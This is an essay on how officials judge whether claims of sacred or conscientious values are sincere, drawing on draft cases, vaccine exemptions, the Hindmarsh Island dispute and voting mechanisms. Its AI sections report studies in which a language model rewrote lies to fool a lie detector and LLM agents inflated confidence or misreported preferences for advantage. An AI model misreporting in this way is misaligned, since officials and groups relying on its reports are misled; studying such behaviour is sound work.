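Elliott Welsh crossed out the words about religious training on his application for conscientious objector status. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that he qualified anyway, because he held his moral objection to killing as strongly as other people hold religious convictions. They would have excluded only people whose beliefs were not deeply held, or who objected solely on grounds of policy, pragmatism or expediency. A fifth justice, Harlan, thought the statute could not be read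 this way, but voted for Welsh because he believed the Constitution did not allow Congress to favour religious objectors over others.

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, with one dissent, that the law on conscientious objectors covered only people who objected to all war. It therefore ruled against two men whose sincerity nobody questioned. Guy Gillette was willing to fight to defend the country or to keep the peace for the United Nations, but not in Vietnam. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, believed that his faith required him to refuse unjust wars and that the Vietnam War was unjust.

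| Case | What the claimant had to show | What the claimant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeger* | A sincere belief as central to their life as belief in God is to a conventional believer | Doubt that God exists |
| *Welsh* | A moral, ethical or religious objection, held as strongly as a traditional religious conviction | Call the belief non-religious and have political reasons too |
| *Gillette* | An objection to all war | Use force in self-defence or to protect their family |

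The Court's main reason in *Gillette* was that officials could not fairly judge objections to a particular war. Such objections depend on facts that change, and officials can hardly separate them from ordinary political disagreement. The justices feared that, of two men with the same complaint about a war, the one who was "more articulate, better educated, or better counseled" would win, and that officials would favour claims that resembled familiar religion.

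In *Gillette*, the Court therefore accepted that the government would override some real convictions in return for a rule that officials could apply evenly. A similar rule for the road would protect only people who object to building on any grave anywhere. It would be easy to administer, but it would not protect Miriam if she cared only about the graves she had tended since childhood.

### The evidence officials use

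In 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the boxer Muhammad Ali's conviction for refusing the draft. The Court listed three things a conscientious objector must show: opposition to war in any form, a basis in religious training and belief, and sincerity. Officials usually have to infer sincerity from five kinds of evidence.

The first kind of evidence is past conduct. Seeger had studied Quaker beliefs closely and spent his spare time working for a Quaker service organisation. A bluffer would find it hard to produce a record like this at short notice. But relying on it favours people whose religious organisations keep records, and someone who prays alone may have nothing to show.

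Making a claim late is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because few people work out what they think about killing before someone orders them to do it. Neither Seeger nor Welsh was a pacifist when he registered for the draft. The Justice Department advised against Ali's claim partly because he made it only when military service was close, although the hearing officer who questioned him had found him sincere. The Supreme Court later said that the department's advice was legally wrong.

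Officials also look for consistency. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld the denial of conscientious objector status to a Jehovah's Witness who had first asked for an exemption as a farmer, promising to grow food for the war effort, and later said that he could not take any part in war. His statements conflict, but that doesn't prove he was insincere, because he could have changed his mind between them.

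A secular motive is also ambiguous evidence. Almost everyone who faces combat has a selfish reason to avoid it, so finding one does little to distinguish insincere claimants from sincere ones. A secular motive is more useful evidence when the claimant first asked for the same thing on secular grounds and made the religious claim only after officials refused.

Finally, officials consider which alternatives the claimant will accept. Seeger's willingness to do hospital work fits an objection to killing better than a wish for an easy life, as does willingness to serve longer than a soldier would. But Arno Jakobson, whose case the Supreme Court decided with Seeger's, first asked for a non-combatant role in the army and eight months later refused that too, because it would strain his conscience. The hearing officer concluded that Jakobson was insincere. Jakobson may have been raising his demands,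 or he may have thought harder about what army life would involve. Jehovah's Witnesses long refused civilian service because they saw it as a substitute for military service, and an official who didn't know this might have taken them for shirkers.

| Evidence | How it can mislead about a convert | About someone inarticulate | About a member of an unfamiliar faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | The convert has had no time to build a record | The claimant may not mention helpful facts | Officials may not recognise the practice as religious |
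| Timing | The same event may prompt both the conversion and the claim | The claimant may put off a difficult form | The faith may forbid earlier disclosure |
| Consistency | Old statements contradict the new belief | Confusion under questioning looks like lying | Officials may apply the rules of a better-known religion |
| Secular motive | Earlier secular reasons are still on file | A practical reason may be easier to put into words | A belief about food, land or health may look secular |
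| Alternatives | The convert may still be learning what the faith allows | The claimant may refuse an offer they misunderstand | The alternative may break a rule officials don't know about |

Few objectors could get a mistake of this kind corrected. Under the draft law, courts had to accept a local board's decision, even a wrong one, unless it had no basis in fact. A trial court convicted Jakobson of refusing to join the army, but an appeals court reversed the conviction. It ordered the charge dismissed because it could not tell whether the draft appeal board had found him insincere or had decided that his beliefs fell outside the exemption.

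### Religious objections to COVID-19 vaccines

American employers faced the same problem in 2021, when many required vaccination against COVID-19. Under federal law, employers must accommodate religious practices unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, received 13,814 complaints of religious discrimination in the year to September 2022, up from 2,111 the year before. It linked the rise to vaccine requirements. These figures exclude requests that employers granted. They also can't show how many objectors were bluffing, because even sincere objectors had rarely needed to ask for an exemption before the vaccine requirements.

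The EEOC advised employers to assume that a request was sincere unless they had an objective reason to doubt it, in which case they could make a limited inquiry. Its reasons for doubt resemble the evidence draft boards used: conduct that conflicts with the belief, a benefit that people would want for secular reasons, and suspicious timing, such as a religious request made after a secular one failed. It also warned that a belief can be sincere even if it is new or imperfectly observed.

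Some employers used questionnaires to test whether objectors were consistent. Many objectors said they could not take vaccines that companies had developed or tested with cell lines descended from aborted fetuses. Conway Regional Health System, in Arkansas, asked these employees to confirm that they also avoided about 30 common medicines, including Tylenol and Tums, which it said had a similar history. Like the principle that Victor would have to apply to his own field, the form commits the person making the claim to giving up more. But an employee who took Tylenol last week may not have known about the cell lines, and a bluffer can sign the form and keep taking Tylenol.

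Large numbers of claims also put pressure on the people judging them. The US military required vaccination too. In June 2022, the Defense Department's acting inspector general warned that the military appeared to be rejecting requests for religious exemptions without considering them individually. He estimated that officials spent an average of about 12 minutes on each request.

Later court rulings mostly concern whether an objection is religious at all, which is harder to decide when people have mixed reasons. In *Passarella v. Aspirus* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed two health workers to pursue claims that combined religious beliefs about their bodies with worries about vaccine safety, because religion was plausibly part of their reason. Another appeals court was stricter in *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2025). A hospital had excused an employee from vaccination but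 required nasal swab tests. She refused them because she believed the swabs could cause cancer and her faith told her to keep harmful substances out of her body. The court held that her view of the swabs was a medical judgment, and that praying about it did not make it religious.

When cases do reach a jury, an employer that disputes sincerity risks a large award. In 2024 a Michigan jury awarded more than $12 million to Lisa Domski, a Catholic whose employer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, had denied that her objection was sincerely religious. An employer that expects such verdicts may accept most claims without much inquiry, which protects sincere employees but also rewards people who are bluffing.

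### The Hindmarsh Island bridge

Two official bodies examined the same claim of a sacred value in a dispute over Hindmarsh Island, South Australia, and came to different conclusions. The island is on the traditional land of the Ngarrindjeri people. Tom and Wendy Chapman's company was building a marina there and could not complete the planned expansion until a bridge replaced the ferry. In 1990 an archaeologist reported burial sites on the island, but an anthropologist hired by the Chapmans found no surviving mythology about particular places there. The state approved the bridge that April.

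In 1994, with construction about to begin, a Ngarrindjeri committee asked the federal government to protect the area. Doreen Kartinyeri, a Ngarrindjeri woman who researched family histories at the state museum, said that an elder she called Auntie Rose had passed on to her sacred knowledge restricted to women. According to this tradition, joining the island to the mainland would leave the Ngarrindjeri unable to reproduce. Deane Fergie, an anthropologist, described the belief in general terms in a report and sealed the details in envelopes for women only. The federal minister, Robert Tickner, had a woman read them for him, and in July he banned the bridge for 25 years. A court later overturned the ban on procedural grounds.

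Other Ngarrindjeri women then said they had never heard of this "women's business". In June 1995 Doug Milera, a Ngarrindjeri man who had opposed the bridge, told a journalist that people had made it up. He later withdrew the statement, saying he had been drunk. The state government appointed a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses. In December 1995 the commission concluded that the bridge's opponents had fabricated the knowledge to get the ban.

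The Chapmans sued Tickner, Fergie and others for their losses. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary* (2001), both sides said at the start that the court need not decide whether the knowledge was genuine, but the question kept coming up in the evidence. Builders finished the bridge during the trial. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chapman v Luminis Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2001), Justice John von Doussa dismissed every claim and said he was "not satisfied" that anyone had fabricated the knowledge.

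| | Royal commission, 1995 | Federal Court, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who affirmed the knowledge | They refused to take part, and the commission did not compel them | Kartinyeri and nine others testified |
| Women who denied it | Twelve testified | Eight of those twelve testified |
| The sealed envelopes | The commission inferred what they contained | Women who knew the contents described them in closed session |
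| Milera's admission | The commission relied on it | He did not testify |
| Burden of proof | Nobody had to prove anything | The Chapmans had to prove fabrication |

The commission had four main grounds for its finding, and von Doussa rejected them all. The first was that the claim had appeared late. He answered that people could be expected to reveal a real secret only when nothing else could save the place, and that an invented one would also appear late, so the timing favoured neither side. He also heard that two Ngarrindjeri men had objected to linking the island with the mainland in January 1994, months before the claim was supposedly invented.

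The second ground was that anthropologists had never recorded such knowledge. The standard work on the Ngarrindjeri, by Ronald and Catherine Berndt, reported almost no religious secrets that men and women kept from each other. Von Doussa pointed out that the Berndts had relied on a few people's memories and admitted gaps. He preferred experts who found traces of support in older records. These included a page of notes from 1939 headed "Birth – Secret", though the woman who wrote it thought she had meant only that births were private. He also doubted the objectivity of a leading expert on the other side, who had decided within hours of hearing about the ban, and before reading Fergie's report, that she was wrong.

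The commission also thought that only Kartinyeri had known the secret. Von Doussa did not accept this, and added that restricted knowledge is by nature unknown to many members of a community. One of the Chapmans' own witnesses said that an aunt had told her about a secret initiation place, which she still felt bound to keep to herself. However, two of Auntie Rose's granddaughters said that she had never passed the women's knowledge on to them. This counts against Kartinyeri's account, though von Doussa thought there could be many reasons why they had not been told.

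Finally, the commission found the belief irrational because it saw no logical connection between a bridge and infertility. Von Doussa said rationality was an inappropriate test of a spiritual belief, which is consistent with the majority opinion in *Ballard*.

His ruling is narrower than a finding that the tradition was genuine. Both bodies decided on the balance of probabilities, taking extra care because the matter was serious. Suppose that in practice this meant being 70 percent sure, and that the evidence was evenly balanced. A judge could then find neither that the women had invented the knowledge nor that it was genuine, so the side with the burden of proof would lose. In 2001 the Chapmans had that burden, and if the women had carried it instead, the same evidence might have defeated them.

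The two bodies also learned different things about sincerity. The commission in effect applied the origin test, because it asked how the belief had arisen in 1994. Von Doussa concluded that the nine women who supported Kartinyeri and the eight who denied the knowledge were all sincere, and that nobody had shown Kartinyeri's account to be a lie. But people who were sincere in 2001 may have come to their beliefs during seven years of argument, as Lena did. Von Doussa warned that hostility, media coverage and pressure to be loyal had almost certainly affected what people on both sides remembered, and he expected any further legal inquiry to face the same difficulty.

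### What the inquiry cost the women

If the women who affirmed the knowledge testified, they might break the rule they were trying to defend, and Kartinyeri believed that revealing the knowledge wrongly could cause sickness or even death. If they stayed silent, the commission would decide without them. They told the commission they were deeply offended that a government would investigate their spiritual beliefs.

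By the time Kartinyeri testified in the Federal Court, she had endured years of public attacks and ill health. She was sometimes angry in the witness box, which von Doussa thought understandable if people had wrongly called her a liar. Reconciliation SA's *a south australian apology* describes how the public treated respected elders as liars and how their cultural authority suffered. In 2010, three years after Kartinyeri died, the South Australian government acknowledged that the women had been wrongly discredited.

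The Federal Court reduced the harm by hearing the secret evidence in closed session. Von Doussa had earlier ruled that the tradition allowed its keepers to tell an outsider, even a man, when this was necessary to protect it. A group judging a similar claim could let the claimants choose one or two people to hear the details, and ask only for the details it needs to decide.

### How often do officials get it wrong?

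Researchers can seldom measure how often officials misjudge sincerity, because a hearing rarely provides a way to find out who was really sincere. In laboratory experiments, the researchers know who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of such experiments in 2006 and found that people who judged statements without special aids were right 54 percent of the time. They recognised 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. At those rates, an official who heard 100 sincere claimants and 100 bluffers would believe 61 of the sincere claimants and 53 of the bluffers. Officials should do better when they can check a claimant's past conduct, but they have little reason to trust their impression of the claimant's manner.

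Disagreement between judges is easier to measure. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions, which often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success with one judge and 88 percent with another. Asylum judges also decide questions of law and assess the danger applicants face, so these figures don't measure disagreement about sincerity alone.

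A group that expects many absolute claims could check how accurately officials judge sincerity by giving the same files to two officials who do not consult each other. One of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 30 percent of the files, their error rates average at least 15 percent. The average is higher if they sometimes both misjudge the same file.

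## Using AI to judge or add up claims

A public body could avoid disagreements between officials by having one AI system judge every claim by the same standard, but the system could repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims. No published study appears to have tested AI on false claims of a sacred value, so the evidence comes from research on other kinds of lies.

### Detecting lies from their wording

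*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to identify false statements by computer. In a typical study, researchers collect statements that they take to be true or false, train a program on most of them and test it on the rest. Across 3,653 programs from 289 reports, the average accuracy was 74.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. Trained people who score statements by hand against a checklist do about as well, so Loconte and colleagues suspect that the words alone allow only 70 to 75 percent accuracy.

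More advanced AI has not clearly raised that limit. Large language models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical methods. Smaller language models did 3.5 points better, usually after researchers had trained them for the task. The review's search for studies ended in March 2025, so it does not cover the newest models.

Accuracy in a real dispute would probably be lower than 74.4 percent. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. Researchers tested about a quarter of the programs on data from a different source than the training data, and accuracy on such data was almost 5 points lower. Some programs that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions. About 40 percent of the reports used fake reviews. In the most popular collection, the true hotel reviews came from a travel website and the false ones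 from paid workers, so a program may have learned to tell travellers from paid workers.

### Arguing for what one does not believe

Someone who falsely calls a burial ground sacred misreports their own belief, and every fact in the statement may be correct, whereas a fake hotel review describes a stay that never happened. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) comes closest to studying lies about belief. It counts an argument as deceptive if the writer does not believe the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

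In the main experiments, each participant read ten statements, such as "camels store fat in their humps" and "camels store water in their humps". Participants chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed their choice and gave a reason. They then wrote one argument for that belief and one for its opposite, in random order. This produced 968 usable texts in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive. Asking for the belief first mattered because people can come to believe a position while defending it, as the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study did.

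Psychologists have long suggested that liars write less, avoid the word "I" and use more negative language. None of these signs had a statistically significant link with deception in the new texts. The programs did about as well as random guessing. On a common measure where guessing scores about 0.5, the best chatbot results were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one setting that labelled almost everything deceptive. Larger models did not do much better. Velutharambath and colleagues also examined one model's explanations of its mistakes. It often took an expression of personal belief as evidence of sincerity, so a judge like that would favour objectors who spoke with feeling.

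These participants had little to lose, and few people feel strongly about camels. The researchers also tested programs on older collections in which people argued for and against their own views on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia. Specially trained programs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on one of these collections. This is the most encouraging result for detecting false convictions, because many people hold these subjects sacred. But Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the programs learned peculiarities of that collection. A style associated with honesty there was associated with lying in other kinds of collections.

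A tactical objector also has an easier task than someone who argues against their own view on abortion, because he does oppose the road and lies only in claiming that nothing could justify it. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025), about 1,040 people wrote a true account of an event in their lives and a version with lies that would benefit them, such as exaggerating the side effects of surgery to get more from an insurer. The typical false version was about two-thirds true. A language model trained for the task told the true versions from the false ones with 64 percent accuracy. An honest account of a grandfather's funeral that ends with one insincere sentence would contain even less false material for a program to detect.

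### Most of the people flagged would be sincere

Suppose a county receives 1,000 absolute claims, of which 200 are tactical, and an AI judge correctly classifies 75 percent of each kind. It flags as tactical 150 of the tactical claims and 200 of the 800 sincere ones, so 57 percent of the claims it flags are sincere.

The county would make fewer mistakes if it believed everyone, because it would be right 80 percent of the time. Loconte and colleagues found the same problem in published research. They estimate that programs average 83.6 percent accuracy when nine in ten statements are of one kind, while always giving the more common answer would be 90 percent accurate.

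A flag raises the chance that a claim is tactical from 20 percent to 43 percent. That may justify asking a few more questions, but it doesn't justify overriding someone if the county uses the five representatives' standard, which requires the chance of real conviction to be below one in ten. With these 1,000 claims, a flag would meet that standard only if the judge were right about 97 percent of the time for both sincere and tactical claimants.

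### Judges that lean towards one answer

AI judges can also mistake true statements for lies much more often than they mistake lies for true statements. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of these studies, the model correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of true statements. On a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70 percent of the time, the model was right 15.9 percent of the time when the share of liars was realistic.

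The same model labelled too many statements true when people talked about their feelings towards friends. It labelled 71.7 percent of those statements true and was right 57.7 percent of the time. An objector's words about a burial ground resemble talk about a friend, but a hearing resembles an interrogation, so the county could not safely predict whether such a model would believe too many objectors or too few.

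Newer models still detect lies poorly. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements from earlier research. They were right 54.6 percent of the time, about the same as people who judge without aids. The researchers based the models' instructions on seven psychological theories of lying. The choice of theory changed average accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, but the share of statements that the models judged true ranged from 32 to 88 percent.

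The most suspicious judgments were based on the theory that honest people give details others could check. An account of what the dead are owed contains few such details, so this theory would probably make a model suspicious of sincere religious objectors. Whoever writes the model's instructions therefore strongly influences which error the county makes, perhaps without realising it.

The table applies these results to the 1,000 claims, on the assumption that the overall accuracy figure is the same for tactical and sincere claimants.

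| Accuracy of the AI judge | Tactical claimants flagged, out of 200 | Sincere claimants flagged, out of 800 | Share of those flagged who are tactical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for both kinds | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| 64% for both kinds | 128 | 288 | 31% |
| 54.6% for both kinds | 109 | 363 | 23% |
| 85.8% for tactical claims, 19.5% for sincere ones | 172 | 644 | 21% |

If the county picked claimants at random, 20 percent of them would be bluffing. The last judge catches the most bluffers, but it flags 80 percent of all claimants, so being flagged is almost no evidence that a claimant is bluffing.

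Companies have released stronger models than any in these studies, and such models may do better. But if sincere and tactical objectors write the same sentence, no model can tell them apart from that sentence alone.

### Rewriting a claim until it passes

A bluffer can use AI too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a lie detector on accounts of personal events. It was 78 percent accurate. They then asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite statements to change the detector's verdict while keeping the meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's verdict and confidence after each attempt.

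| Successful rewrites | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Making a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Making a true statement pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The model took an average of 2.4 attempts to get its best result with a lie, compared with 4.2 for people. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that it made general changes that the detector associated with truth, whichever way it was supposed to push the verdict. This may explain why it did so well with lies but failed in the other direction.

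Suppose all 200 bluffers in the county have AI rewrite their claims with the same success, while the 800 sincere objectors write their own. The 75-percent-accurate judge now flags about 19 bluffers and still flags 200 sincere people. About 91 percent of the people it flags are sincere, compared with 77 percent of those it clears, so a flag is now weak evidence that someone is telling the truth. If the sincere objectors also used AI, the judge would probably clear nearly everyone.

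The language model had seen the detector's verdicts, so the county could make such rewriting harder by keeping them secret. But secrecy would also prevent a sincere objector from learning why the county doubted her. A bluffer might still succeed by practising on a similar detector.

### Evidence beyond the wording

Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception. AI may be more useful for finding evidence than for judging how a statement sounds.

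An AI interviewer could conduct longer interviews than officials have time for. It could ask every objector about the flood wall, the shrine and the corner without graves, vary the details and follow up on unclear answers. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which interviews designed to make lying mentally harder led to 71 percent accuracy in telling lies from truth, compared with 56 percent for ordinary interviews. But nobody has shown that such interviews also improve accuracy for claims about values.

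AI could also search old council minutes, letters and newspapers for what an objector said before anyone proposed the road. A ten-year-old letter asking the council to repair the cemetery fence would be good evidence, like a vow made before the group offered any deference. An official can read the letter and check that the AI has not misquoted it. AI could help collect records of past conduct too, such as years of unpaid work on the graves.

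These methods would still miss some people. Lena has talked herself into her belief, so an interviewer would find no difference between what she says and what she thinks. A bluffer can rehearse with a chatbot that asks the likely questions and points out contradictions. He can also invent a diary, so records someone else has kept are better evidence than those an objector produces.

The most informative records may be the most private. Phone locations could show who visits the graves, and private messages could show what people tell their friends about the road. But a county that collected them would spy on hundreds of sincere residents to catch a few bluffers. Some residents may also be unable to share what they know because their tradition restricts it, as the Ngarrindjeri women's did. Uploading such knowledge to a computer system could break the rule they want to protect.

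A more modest arrangement would let objectors choose which private records to submit, confine the AI's own searches to public documents, and treat missing records as no evidence either way. An official would then decide, but that doesn't guarantee a better result. Loconte and colleagues note that people tend to make an accurate lie detector perform worse when they take part in its judgments, and that in other conditions they rely on its advice too much.

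### When a long appeal no longer shows effort

A carefully written appeal used to be modest evidence of commitment, because people rarely spend a weekend writing about something they hardly care about. AI can now write one in seconds. The best evidence on the effects of this change comes from job applications, where employers are judging ability rather than conviction.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They measured how closely each application fitted the job advertisement and used click records to estimate how long the applicant spent on it. Before language models became common, well-fitted applications took more effort, and the people who wrote them were more likely to complete the job. A noticeably better fit (by one standard deviation) improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where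 most people asked for $30 to $250.

After people began using language models, employers paid much less attention to this fit, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, a better fit was associated with less effort. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation is of an extreme case, but it shows that people with something real to communicate lose when the signal stops being informative.

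Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a Columbia Business School study, found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 percent. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but this did not win them more interviews because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned about the use of AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

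A group might respond by expecting longer and more detailed appeals. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how this can hurt sincere objectors. Suppose a successful appeal would spare a bluffer a loss equal to 4 units of effort. Without AI, each page takes a bluffer 1 unit but takes a sincere objector only 0.5, because she already knows what she wants to say. An appeal of just over four pages then takes the bluffer more effort than it is worth, and takes the sincere objector about 2 units.

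Now suppose AI cuts the effort of writing a page to 0.2 for the bluffer and 0.15 for the sincere objector. The bluffer is willing to write almost 20 pages, so the sincere objector has to write slightly more than that, which takes a total effort of about 3. Each page takes her less effort than before, but proving her sincerity takes more. The official also has five times as much to read.

Vaccari's model includes a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Employers seem to want something similar. According to Vaccari, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that they now rely more on work histories. For the burial ground, the nearest equivalent is probably a record of conduct from before the dispute. The group could also give a long appeal no more weight than a short one, which would at least spare honest people the effort of writing a long one.

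### Learning from people's ratings

An AI system can combine what many people want instead of judging each person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people choose the better of two answers. A program uses these choices to estimate what people value, and training then rewards the AI for producing more of it. A county could similarly train a planning assistant by asking residents to choose between pairs of road plans.

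*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of combining different people's preferences can reward misreporting. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the trained system almost as bad as possible for the group as a whole. "Strategyproof" roughly means "incentive-compatible".

The proof relies on a rater who exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about. Suppose one resident wants a particular plan, and it is the only one with a stone wall. In every comparison, this resident chooses whichever plan has more stonework. The program then assigns stone walls an extremely high value and recommends the resident's plan. The resident never has to make an absolute claim about the graves, so a county that watched only for such claims would miss the manipulation.

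Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, which give raters no reason to lie. With *k* raters, any such method can, in the worst case, produce a result only one *k*th as good for the group as the best one available. The reason, closely related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two outcomes.

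Suppose there are five raters and the method picks whichever plan the first rater values most. Plan A is worth 0.99 to the first rater and 1 to each of the others, for a total of 4.99. Plan B is worth 1 to the first rater and nothing to anyone else. The method chooses B, which has about a fifth of A's total value. A method that can only choose between two fixed plans can do just as badly if both are worth almost nothing to everyone.

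Their remedy gives up perfect protection. It first estimates how much each rater values each feature of a plan, with a margin of error, using only that rater's comparisons. It then takes the median value for each feature, which one extreme rater can't move far. Finally, it finds the worst outcome of each possible policy within the margin of error and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is best.

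A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons. The method also loses some accuracy, and the guaranteed limit on its error has two parts. The first part halves when four times as many people take part. The second grows with the number of people, so if the panel doubles, each member must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part level. The guarantee is therefore weak for a panel of five representatives, while a panel of 500 residents would need a very large number of comparisons from each person.

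These guarantees also assume the system can adjust each feature of a plan independently. If the only route that avoids the graves is also the most expensive, the county can't choose protection and cost separately, and the guarantees don't apply. The median also ignores how strongly a sincere family feels.

### AI agents that report for people

People may also let AI agents rate, vote or negotiate for them, so a group needs to know whether the agents will exaggerate. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 600 small elections under five voting rules. In half of them, the AI voter could get a better result with a dishonest ballot, which a computer establishes by checking every possible ballot. Voting at random produces a dishonest ballot that helps the voter 22 percent of the time. The paper describes only the test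 and baselines like this one, and does not report how any language model voted.

Other experiments show that some agents misreport when it helps them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models stated how confident they were in answers that the researchers had already fixed. When higher confidence made selection more likely, the models reported confidence about 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral request, and 95.8 percent of the eligible agents got past the cutoff. Agents might similarly exaggerate how important or sacred a value is when they file objections under a rule that favours strong feelings.

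*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested LLM agents under rules that assign people to places based on their stated preferences. Under one rule that allows manipulation, agents with full information gained by misreporting their preferences. Under another such rule, misreporting often left them worse off, so an agent may exaggerate even when doing so hurts it.

An incentive-compatible rule, which makes honesty the best strategy, doesn't guarantee that AI agents will be honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small language models on the same bidding task under such a rule. One bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one trial, though it usually came close, and the outcome was efficient every time. Both models were weak by late 2026 standards, but the result is a good reason to test the particular model that people will use.

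*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) adapted Crawford and Sobel's model of an informed sender and an official to test eight language models. By default, the language models reported the true number plus exactly the amount by which their interests differed from the official's, so an official who knew that amount could subtract it to recover the true number.

The models with stronger reasoning could also work out the vaguer messages that the theory predicts, once the researchers told them how many messages there should be. Using those messages usually made the sender worse off, because the official in the test had already learned to correct for exaggeration. According to the paper, this doesn't show what the models would do if vague messages helped the sender. An official also couldn't correct for exaggeration in the yes-or-no decision about the road, where every objector's agent has a reason to report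 −10.

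## Charging for priority

An objector reports −10 about the road because they lose nothing by making the stronger report. A group can change that by charging anyone whose report changes the result an amount equal to everyone else's loss from the change. The group then only has to find out whether stopping the road is worth that payment to the objector, without judging whether the objector is sincere.

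### The Clarke tax

The economist Edward Clarke described such a charge in 1971. Each of the five representatives reports, in money, what they would gain or lose from the road, and the group builds it if the total is above zero. For each person, the group then works out what it would have decided without that person's report. Anyone whose report changed the decision pays the total that the others lose from the change. The money goes to someone outside the group.

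The four supporters report gains of 2, 2, 2 and 1, so without the fifth representative they would build the road and gain 7 in total. If the fifth stops the road, the fifth pays 7.

| The fifth's true loss from the road | After an honest report | After a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The group builds the road and the fifth loses 4 | Reporting −10 stops the road, and the fifth pays 7 |
| 9 | The fifth stops the road and pays 7 | Reporting −5 lets the road through, and the fifth loses 9 |

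Honesty is best for the fifth because the fifth's report never affects the price. The other four reports set it at 7, and the fifth's report only determines whether the fifth "buys" at that price. By reporting honestly, the fifth buys when the loss is above 7 and declines when it is below, which is what the fifth would want. Honesty is best whatever the others report, so the rule is incentive-compatible.

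Supporters can owe the tax too. If the fifth loses 6, the total is +1 and the group builds the road. Removing any one of the three supporters who gain 2 would make the total −1, so each of them pays 1.

The tax works even with a single infinite claim. A fifth representative who reports an infinite loss stops the road and still pays only 7. But if a supporter also reports an infinite gain, the total is again undefined.

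Collusion is a serious weakness. Suppose a sixth representative would lose 1 from the road. Honest reports total 7 − 4 − 1 = 2, so the group should build. But if the two objectors agree to report −20 each, the total is −33. Removing either report still leaves a total of −13, so neither objector alone changed the result and neither pays anything. Once one of them has reported −20, the other gains nothing by breaking the agreement.

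The revenue also causes a problem, because giving it to the four supporters would encourage them to exaggerate. They have just lost a road worth 7 to them, and if they split the fifth person's payment of 7, each would get 1.75. But a supporter who expected this could report a gain of 3 instead of 2, which would raise the fifth person's charge to 8 and every supporter's share to 2. The group therefore has to send the money elsewhere, and the supporters get neither the road nor the payment. In a town of 10,000, a refund shared among everyone would distort people's reports much less, because each person's share would be small.

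Finally, the tax measures what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. If one unit is $1,000, a rich resident who dislikes traffic noise enough to pay $9,000 can stop the road for $7,000, but a poor family whose relatives lie in the burial ground may not have $7,000.

### Votes that cost their square

In quadratic voting, the method behind the credits in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, the total price of a person's votes on a proposal is the square of the number they buy. The fourth vote therefore costs 16 − 9 = 7, and the seventh costs 49 − 36 = 13. A resident who values each vote at 7 buys four, and one who values each at 14 buys seven, so caring twice as much leads to about twice as many votes. If every vote cost 5, both residents would buy as many as they could afford.

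Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved that the result gets closer to the best one for the group as the number of voters grows. They also showed that the simple argument isn't quite right, because it assumes a vote has the same chance of changing the result whoever casts it. Their proof is for large electorates, so it doesn't guarantee a good result for a group of five.

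To avoid favouring the rich, a group can give its members equal budgets of credits instead of using money. Suppose each representative gets 100 credits for ten decisions. Someone who spreads them evenly can cast three votes on every decision, or 30 in all. Someone who makes the most extreme claim possible about the road casts ten votes on it and has no credits left for the other nine decisions. Someone who divides the credits equally between two extreme claims can cast only seven votes on each.

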